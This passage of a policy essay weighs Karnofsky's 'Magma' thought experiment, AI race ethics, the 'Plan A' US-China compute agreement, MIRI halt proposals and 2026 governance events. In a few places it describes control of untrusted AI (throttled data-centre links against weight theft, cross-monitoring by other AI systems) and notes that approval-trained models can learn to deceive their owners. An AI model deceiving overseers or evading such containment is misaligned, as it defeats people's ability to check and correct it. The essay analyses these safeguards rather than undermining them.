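Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founded it with her brother Dario. Karnofsky disclosed the marriage in the playbook. When a reader asked how much of Anthropic the family owned, he added that his wife held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI but declined to say how much. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

In February 2025 Mathews and Goldman reported, in Fortune's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, that Holden Karnofsky had joined the company the month before. Anthropic had not announced the appointment, but it confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy and on safety planning for highly advanced AI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes the job similarly.

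His ties don't affect whether the advice to Magma follows from the assumptions, which readers can check for themselves. They matter more when readers have to rely on his judgement, as with his claim that people can tell roughly which companies are good. Someone whose family stands to gain a great deal from one company's success may misjudge that question without noticing, so readers have reason to look for a second opinion.

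She can't tell from the ties which way to correct for the bias, or how far. Karnofsky complained that people had more than once wrongly inferred his views on particular questions from his marriage. Anyone who believed that careful companies could do good might well join one, so his move to Anthropic also suggests that he meant what he wrote. He was already married to Amodei when he published the playbook, but he didn't join Anthropic until about a year and a half later, so he did not write the playbook or the essays on Magma as an employee.

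By 2026 he was applying the same reasoning to his own employer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues against a lone slowdown partly on the grounds that it is not good to get "responsible actors" to slow down when others won't. That applies to Anthropic only if Anthropic is a responsible actor. In 2022 he could stipulate that Magma was one, but no one can stipulate that about a real company.

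In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later argued for dropping. That is some defence of Karnofsky personally, but it doesn't help anyone who supported the company because of those commitments. It also shows why trusting the people who run a company today is a poor substitute for knowing what will bind their successors.

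### Judging one's own case

Any developer can decide that it is the responsible one. According to Mathews and Goldman, the Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 partly because they feared it was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. Other founders have said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, frightened them so much that they had to start their own companies to get ahead of him. Each founder may have been right about the people already in the race. But if five companies all believe that they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and every new entrant leaves the others less time.

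Karnofsky's footnote about the bias towards acting first sets a high bar only for his last resort, knowingly deploying a dangerous system. The same bias can do harm much earlier, when founders decide to enter the race or raise more money for it.

The danger grows with the number of companies. Suppose deploying would be a mistake, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of convincing itself otherwise. The chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a higher bar for deployment reduces each developer's chance of error to 2%, that chance falls to about 10%. Karnofsky did not say how high the bar should be or who should decide whether a developer has met it.

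William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, tried to answer both questions in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He began thinking about them when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by how dangerous they are. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model in the most dangerous category, "Critical". A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI should be free to endanger the world if it thought that was right. He and several colleagues objected, and the company committed to reducing the risk of such models before releasing them. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the internal advisory group.

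The executive's question is very close to one that Karnofsky asked about Magma. It is reasonable to ask it about Magma, which is good by assumption. But a real executive who asks it about his own company is assuming that the company is good, which outsiders need him to prove.

By Saunders's definition, a company is racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people to help itself win, because it thinks its own victory would be better for the world than a rival's. Magma does this whenever it accepts a risk to others to stay ahead of less careful developers. Saunders did not rule out racing, but he wanted the company to check that the race was really close, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be, and seriously try to negotiate even if that seemed unlikely to work.

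He also thought that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits were greater. He suggested the benefits might have to be ten times the harm, to allow for errors in the calculation. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Magma can prevent this by deploying first. If the benefits only had to exceed the harm, Magma could deploy a system with a 39% chance of catastrophe, but if they had to be ten times the harm, the chance could be at most 4%.

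He gave up this margin after a reader objected that it would stop even honest and responsible developers from doing much. He suggested instead that a developer should be about 95% confident, after allowing for its own bias, that its action would do more good than harm. He was still suspicious of anyone who wanted to go ahead when the good and harm were nearly equal. The new standard is less restrictive, but a developer can more easily deceive itself about meeting it, because confidence is easier to inflate than a ratio of measured risks. The standard therefore depends more on who checks the estimate.

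Saunders wanted people with no conflict of interest to take part in the decision, and independent reviewers to examine the case for it. He thought a company's safety researchers needed this check too, because people who have spent a long time building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it might still go wrong. This is a problem for Magma even if everyone there is sincere, because in the thought experiment its own staff carry out most of the audits and decide what the results mean.

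Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, would not leave the decision to the companies. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a plan which needs OpenAI's Sam Altman to say yes is probably the wrong plan. They say that if he tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, another company or country would carry on. They advise governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and monitoring, and to give the heads of AI companies no veto.

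Their argument doesn't refute the advice to Magma, but it makes that advice much less important. If one company's good conduct can't prevent the catastrophe, effort is better spent restraining all the companies than finding a good one. Karnofsky could reply that companies will keep making decisions until governments restrain them, and that those decisions are worth influencing in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the executives they have dealt with do not seem honest enough to make agreements with. They rely partly on private conversations, so readers have to take their word for this, much as they have to take Karnofsky's word on which companies are relatively good.

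Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless compare the companies' leaders. If a policymaker had to consult one, they would suggest Hassabis as the "least bad" option, because he is the only one they have seen consistently keep his word. They call this a low-confidence and purely relative recommendation, and they still advise against giving him any influence over policy. Accepting Karnofsky's claim that people can rank the companies therefore doesn't require concluding that the top-ranked company deserves help.

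### When the most careful company should stand aside

Even if everyone knew which company was the most careful, it would not always be the right one to deploy. In Lifland and Siegmann's example, the first company has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and its rival has a 4% chance, but the rival can still end up with the better-aligned system, partly through luck. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so a company that has spent less on safety may happen to have chosen a better one.

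With the same test results as before, a 2% estimate four times out of five and 42% the fifth time, the world's chance of getting a well-aligned system depends on how the first company responds to the lower figure:

| What the first company does after a discouraging test | Overall chance that the deployed system is well aligned |
|---|---|
| Deploys its own system anyway | 10% |
| Always lets its rival deploy instead | 11.6% |
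| Explains away half of these results and deploys, otherwise lets its rival deploy | 10.8% |

The figure for a company that always stands aside is 20% × 42% + 80% × 4%. A company that deceives itself half the time loses half of the gain, and its announcements become much less informative. When a company that never deceives itself announces an encouraging result, outsiders can put the chance that its system is well aligned at 42%. If the company explains away half of its bad results, that chance is only about 15%. If it explains away all of them, the announcement gives outsiders no information, and the chance remains 10%.

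The example doesn't depend on a large gap between the companies' chances. In a deliberately oversimplified model, Lifland and Siegmann imagined a company that puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival. They calculated a 30% chance that, after testing its own system, the company would conclude that its rival's system was the better bet.

So a supporter who cares about safety should want the best-aligned system to be deployed, which is different from wanting the most careful company to win. Even the best policy in the example fails more than 88% of the time, so persuading both companies to wait, if anyone could, would almost certainly be better than choosing between them.

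A company's promise to stand aside gives little assurance unless the company has arranged in advance how to keep it. OpenAI had a "merge and assist" clause, under which it would join another project instead of competing with it, but Saunders thought this mostly unrealistic. The agreement that Lifland and Siegmann proposed would need to specify which tests count and who reads the results, because a company that gets a discouraging result has a strong incentive to question the test.

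### Conditions a company would have to meet

Defenders could make the no-endorsement reply more convincing by saying what a real company must do before anyone treats it as a candidate for Magma's role. They should choose the conditions before they look at particular companies. Otherwise they may pick the ones that their favourite already meets. Several of the proposals and complaints above suggest conditions that outsiders could check:

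| Condition | What outsiders could look at |
|---|---|
| The company has written down when it would stop racing | The published conditions, and what it did when they came about |
| It doesn't push the frontier forward | Whether its new models outperform everything its rivals have released |
| People without a financial stake help decide whether to deploy | Who they are, what they can see and whether they can stop a release |
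| It will stand aside for a better-aligned system | A signed agreement with a rival that names the tests and who will judge them |
| It supports outside checks on its own decisions | What it says to legislators about specific bills |

The condition on lobbying is hard to meet even for a company with a good reputation. Saunders criticized Anthropic for persuading California legislators in 2024 to remove a proposed state body for frontier AI from a safety bill. Anthropic thought the body's mandate was too vague and that it might do harm. Saunders could also imagine it working badly, but it would only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have imposed fines. He thought a responsible company would have tried to improve it.

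Companies already publish a lot about their own safety work, but outsiders often cannot verify it. GovAI observed that Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its public reports, so it is largely "grading its own homework". The policy requires an independent review of those reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic says no well-established organizations exist to do more. GovAI's researchers replied that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. They also suggested that the company promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which outsiders could check more easily than good intentions.

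Karnofsky's experience is a reason to choose such conditions cautiously. He found that when staff consider a safety requirement unreasonable, they may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose, and that a rigid promise can commit a company to measures that no longer help. This objection applies more strongly to rules that bind a company than to conditions that people place on their own support for it. An employee can decide in advance what would make her resign, or a funder what would make him stop funding the company, without forcing the company to do anything. Saunders later suggested that people at AI companies should keep in mind how promising a campaign for a pause would have to look before they would quit and support it.

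Writers who use Magma can do the same in print. If Karnofsky had said what conduct would disqualify a company from getting help, and then applied that test to Anthropic by name, readers would have found it harder to treat his playbook as a case for Anthropic.

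## Applying the lessons to governments and coalitions

Even a company that met all those conditions would lack the powers of a government, and a government might take over the company's decisions. Defenders of the thought experiment reply that its lessons apply to governments too.

In 2022, Karnofsky wrote about Magma and IAIA, his imaginary international agency, to keep the discussion concrete. He thought readers could mostly infer from those two what other actors should do. Clymer more cautiously said that his plan doesn't directly apply to governments, though he thought the same considerations apply to a joint project.

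The difference arises partly because Karnofsky and Clymer generalized from different examples. Karnofsky's IAIA already does public work, such as judging companies and advising governments, so his readers can compare a real regulator with it. Clymer described only a company, and he claimed only that the considerations carry over, not the specific instructions. An official who has never trained a model still has to weigh acting against holding back, but she can't use Clymer's advice that early safety work shouldn't slow the company by more than about 5%.

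### Six pieces of advice

Some of the advice to Magma carries over much better than the rest.

| Advice to Magma | What carries over | What needs a government's powers or legitimacy | What changes when several partners must check one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | The methods, because a model trained on human approval can learn to deceive any owner | Requiring every developer to do the work, and paying for it over decades | Partners have to agree which test results are good enough, but can set their AI systems to watch one another's |
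| Security | Protecting weights and containing models that nobody yet trusts | Counter-espionage and defence against the most capable state attackers | Inspectors have to see what a data centre is doing without being able to steal from it |
| Information sharing | Publishing evidence of danger | Ordering companies to disclose what they would rather keep secret | Partners need openness to detect cheating, so they can't share only what they choose |
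| Deals with rivals | The aim of making it safe for everyone to slow down | Binding all of a country's companies at once, including unwilling ones | No court stands above the partners, so each has to be able to catch the others cheating |
| Defensive deployment | Using safe systems to find and patch security holes | Access to power grids, armed forces and other public systems | A partner may mistake a defensive system for a weapon |
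| Suppressing dangerous projects | The reasons for doing it | Sanctions, searches, export controls and force | Partners have to agree on the evidence and on who acts, or one of them may start a war |

The alignment advice applies almost unchanged to governments and coalitions, while the advice on information sharing changes the most. Karnofsky left open how Magma should decide which developers were cautious enough to receive sensitive findings. Governments that distrust each other can avoid that decision by agreeing that everyone sees the same findings, but they then can't keep dangerous knowledge from a careless partner.

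Karnofsky gave the job of suppressing dangerous projects to governments from the start, and Magma could only urge them to do it, so there is little to carry over from the company's case to theirs. He also warned that anyone who approaches a government about the danger should know how it is likely to react, because officials who learn how powerful AI has become may decide to deploy it before their rivals do. This warning matters more for states than for companies.

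*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a single large project to build human-level AI. Some would suit Magma just as well, such as a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. Others would make little sense in a company, such as a geopolitics division to track adversaries' progress and plan for threats of military action, and a group to develop ways to verify international agreements. The project would also need a plan for insiders who try to seize power, which is a greater danger if an army backs the project.

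A government has a better claim than a company to decide what risks its citizens should run, at least if they can vote it out. It has no such claim to decide for people in other countries, who would die in the same catastrophe. Saunders's objection to imposing risks on others therefore applies to a government acting alone almost as much as to a company.

### How Plan A works

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, two governments take the role of the cautious leader. In this scenario, which the project recommends, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

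In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, a series of alarming models in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it can't control events while the race continues. It also believes that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees because it shares many of the same worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The scenario stipulates that America is wise, but every other country in it follows its own interests, including by trying to thwart the Americans.

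Neither side trusts the other, so the authors designed the deal to work even if each expects the other to cheat whenever it can. It has three parts:

- The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips. This is fairly easy, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories, in places such as Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them.
- They locate the chips that already exist, using customer records and the fact that a data centre the size of a small city is hard to hide.
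- They move nearly all chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

Companies keep training models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries join as observers with little say, in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s, the partners stop increasing capability once systems are about as able as the most gifted people, and they use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

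Because the partners don't assume these systems are trustworthy, they keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. They also search everybody who enters or leaves, and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Around 2040, once the partners are very confident in the alignment work, they give AI the final say over a few matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.

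The partners decide what to prohibit by looking at one another's research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". A METR researcher explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence why this would help, after METR had spent months assessing the risks at several AI companies. METR had to choose its questions in advance and show how each related to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted from the published version. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

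If everyone could see the research, outsiders could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and competitors' staff would have the knowledge and motive to report violations. The researcher conceded that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. A more limited system based on outside auditors was more likely.

The agreement extends well beyond AI companies. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that even the slowed-down economy roughly doubles every year. At that pace, a modest difference in growth would soon upset the balance between the partners. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. The partners therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both can monitor, a task the advice to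 Magma doesn't cover.

### What the agreement does to inaction risk

Magma had to keep moving because a less careful developer might deploy first. An agreement that both sides can verify removes much of this risk and most of the case for racing. In Plan A, the partners get time from the deal rather than from a lead like Magma's, and the United States gives up much of its lead in return. The lead still matters before the deal, since China signs partly because it is behind. That is a reason for the United States to be ahead when negotiations begin, but not for its companies to speed up if they expect no negotiations.

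Inaction risk remains, and Alexander explains why the partners shouldn't wait fifty years. The deal may collapse. The United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. China might also have hidden the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors failed to find. The AI Futures Project calculated that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms will make dangerous systems cheaper to train, until a few scattered computers are enough. Alexander adds that a nuclear war or pandemic that AI could have prevented might happen during the delay, a reason the scenario's main text leaves out.

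A small model shows how these dangers limit the delay. As in the earlier example of Magma's choice, let deploying today carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careless actor's system a 40% risk. Suppose, more pessimistically than before, that safety work only halves the risk of deploying every two years. If the deal has a chance *h* of failing each year, the chance that it has held for *T* years is *S* = (1 − *h*)ᵀ. Writing *D* for the risk of deploying by then, and assuming that a careless actor deploys if the deal fails, the total risk is:

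*S* × *D* + (1 − *S*) × 40%

If *h* is 3%, a two-year delay lowers the total risk to 11.8% and a five-year delay lowers it to 8.7%. With a ten-year delay, the risk is back up to 11.0% because the deal has more time to fail. If *h* is 1%, the total risk with a ten-year delay is 4.4%, and the best delay is about eight years.

Magma made the same comparison of risks, but with the rival's chance of deploying instead of the deal's chance of failing. The partners can lower *h* by improving inspections or making cheating less rewarding, whereas Magma could do little about its rivals. Plan A therefore extends the company's reasoning about risk but replaces the strategy that Karnofsky and Clymer drew from it. Much of the technical advice still applies, because the partners still use closely watched AI systems to work on alignment, as Magma would have.

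### Racing or halting

A state could also behave like Magma without making a deal. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now concentrates on AI policy, examined this possibility. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI and rated the danger of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
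|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races to control advanced AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

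These ratings are judgements, and MIRI favours a halt. They still help test whether the lessons apply to governments, because the national project is close to Magma's strategy with a state in charge. The project has to keep its lead, avoid building misaligned AI and prevent terrorists from obtaining its systems. Centralising development makes it easier to keep the systems from terrorists, so Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse low. But a state with a decisive lead could dominate other states, which gives them a reason to attack before it gains that lead. Its own leaders could also use the technology to stay in power. A private company in the lead would pose these dangers too, but Karnofsky left most of them for Phase 3, after the alignment problem was largely under control.

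The sabotage scenario conflicts with some of the security advice from Magma's advisers, who want security to be as strong as possible. In this scenario, countries can deter one another only if they can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, so security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but not rival states.

Barnett and Scher separate building an off switch from deciding to use it. People who disagree about the danger could still support building one as a precaution. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to bring about and would not be a complete strategy, since somebody would eventually have to decide how to resume.

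A later paper from the same group, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover some new models that need less computation than models already released. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

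The coalition would also prohibit some research. The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need fewer than 10²², and developers could train it without being monitored. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limits last. Plan A calls for publishing most research, which makes algorithms very hard to contain. It relies on the partners to steer progress towards methods that need more chips.

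The two proposals also disagree about using AI to solve alignment, which Magma's plan depends on. Plan A's partners eventually use very capable AI for this. Scher and colleagues call relying on such automated research an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to use. They would halt development before anyone trains such systems. If they are right, a government with more money than Magma still makes the same mistake if it copies Magma's alignment plan.

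Their estimates of delay partly support the defenders of the thought experiment. They think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Karnofsky's interval of 6 to 24 months looks too long for a single company but roughly matches this range, so the lead in his scenario is more realistic for a country or a pair of countries than for the company he wrote about.

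Governments would still face something like Magma's choice over projects outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues would answer a dangerous project with diplomacy and sanctions, then with whatever means could disrupt it. They also accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The second option is also Magma's last resort, and a head of state is at least as likely as a chief executive to think the world would be safer if she acted first.

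They concede that their plan would cost industry a great deal, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and suggest that countries begin with measures to build confidence and openness.

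### The officials who read the evidence

Critics of Magma say that everything depends on the character of the people in charge. One critic of Plan A, who considers it the best blueprint published, says the same of its officials. Inspectors can find that a data centre's records don't match, but somebody has to decide whether this is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. Somebody also has to decide whether a company's argument for its model's safety is sound or wishful. The critic points to Plan A's own appendix on how it might fail. In several of its scenarios, the monitoring works, but disaster happens because regulators defer to companies, officials approve unsafe models that they want to succeed, or a leader decides to break the limits and dares the others to stop him.

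Plan A's defenders can reply that the deal relies on incentives, not good character. The partners place their newest computers where the other side can reach and destroy them, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. A leader who breaks the agreement to get ahead may lose the computers he needs to do it, so even an unscrupulous leader who wants to keep them has a reason to comply. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, similarly reads the plan as an argument for "a compute treaty, not a set of voluntary lab promises".

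The reply is strong when the concern is deliberate cheating. Magma's own staff decide what its audits mean, and they have strong reasons to be lenient. In Plan A, the other side reads the same evidence and gains by finding a violation, so each side has to justify its conduct to people who are inclined to doubt it.

It is much weaker when both sides want the same thing. Suppose that both countries expect a new model to make them very rich, and that each country's reviewers have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If they share the same hopes and rely on the same tests, it could be as high as 30%, in which case the second review adds nothing. Neither country has cheated, so neither has a reason to destroy the other's computers. Incentives against cheating are least able to prevent failures caused by shared optimism, because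 everybody involved thinks they are complying.

The critic wants officials to adopt a public standard of conduct before they come under pressure, with commitments such as telling the truth when it is against their interests and repairing the harm they cause. This might help people notice when a colleague is explaining away bad news. But an official who can rationalize approving an unsafe model can probably also convince himself that he has told the truth. An outside group that could block a model and had no share in the profits would do more, though somebody would have to choose that group and protect its independence.

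### Steps towards joint slowing in 2026

By December 2026 companies and governments had talked a good deal about slowing down together. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for more outside oversight and a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development within nine hours. The endorsement required little of them. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that they faced competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. The industry's proposals therefore depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation.

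On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, though a company that ignored it might be embarrassed. Karnofsky's IAIA could impose roughly the same penalty by relying on its reputation. But IAIA would have inspected companies and judged them independently, whereas the accord mostly asks companies to police themselves.

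The United States and China had announced their own arrangements a few days earlier. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Americans call super intelligence, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and that they would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

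Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures like these. A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods would make it easier to agree on limits later. But these measures don't limit how large a model either country may train or give either country's inspectors access to the other's data centres, so inaction risk is about as high as before.

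Trump showed little interest in going further. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could make accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit training. The two governments' positions are in effect the reverse of those in the Plan A scenario, where an American president proposes the deal and has to persuade China.

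On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to legislate instead of relying on promises. He wanted it to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and to let the government block dangerous training runs or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic's self-imposed rule sets a wait of 14 days. The gap suggests how much more caution a company may accept if its rivals have to do the same.

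The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but without the inspectors and chip counts needed to check compliance. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, objected that only large companies could afford to follow the rules Amodei proposed. That objection is fair for costly audits of every model, but much weaker for limits that apply only to the largest training runs.

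Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the group will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit that November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would rest on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Burnham hasn't proposed a limit on training. If the G20 agreed to one at that summit and only then began work on the monitoring equipment that Plan A requires, inspectors couldn't use it until late 2028 at the earliest.
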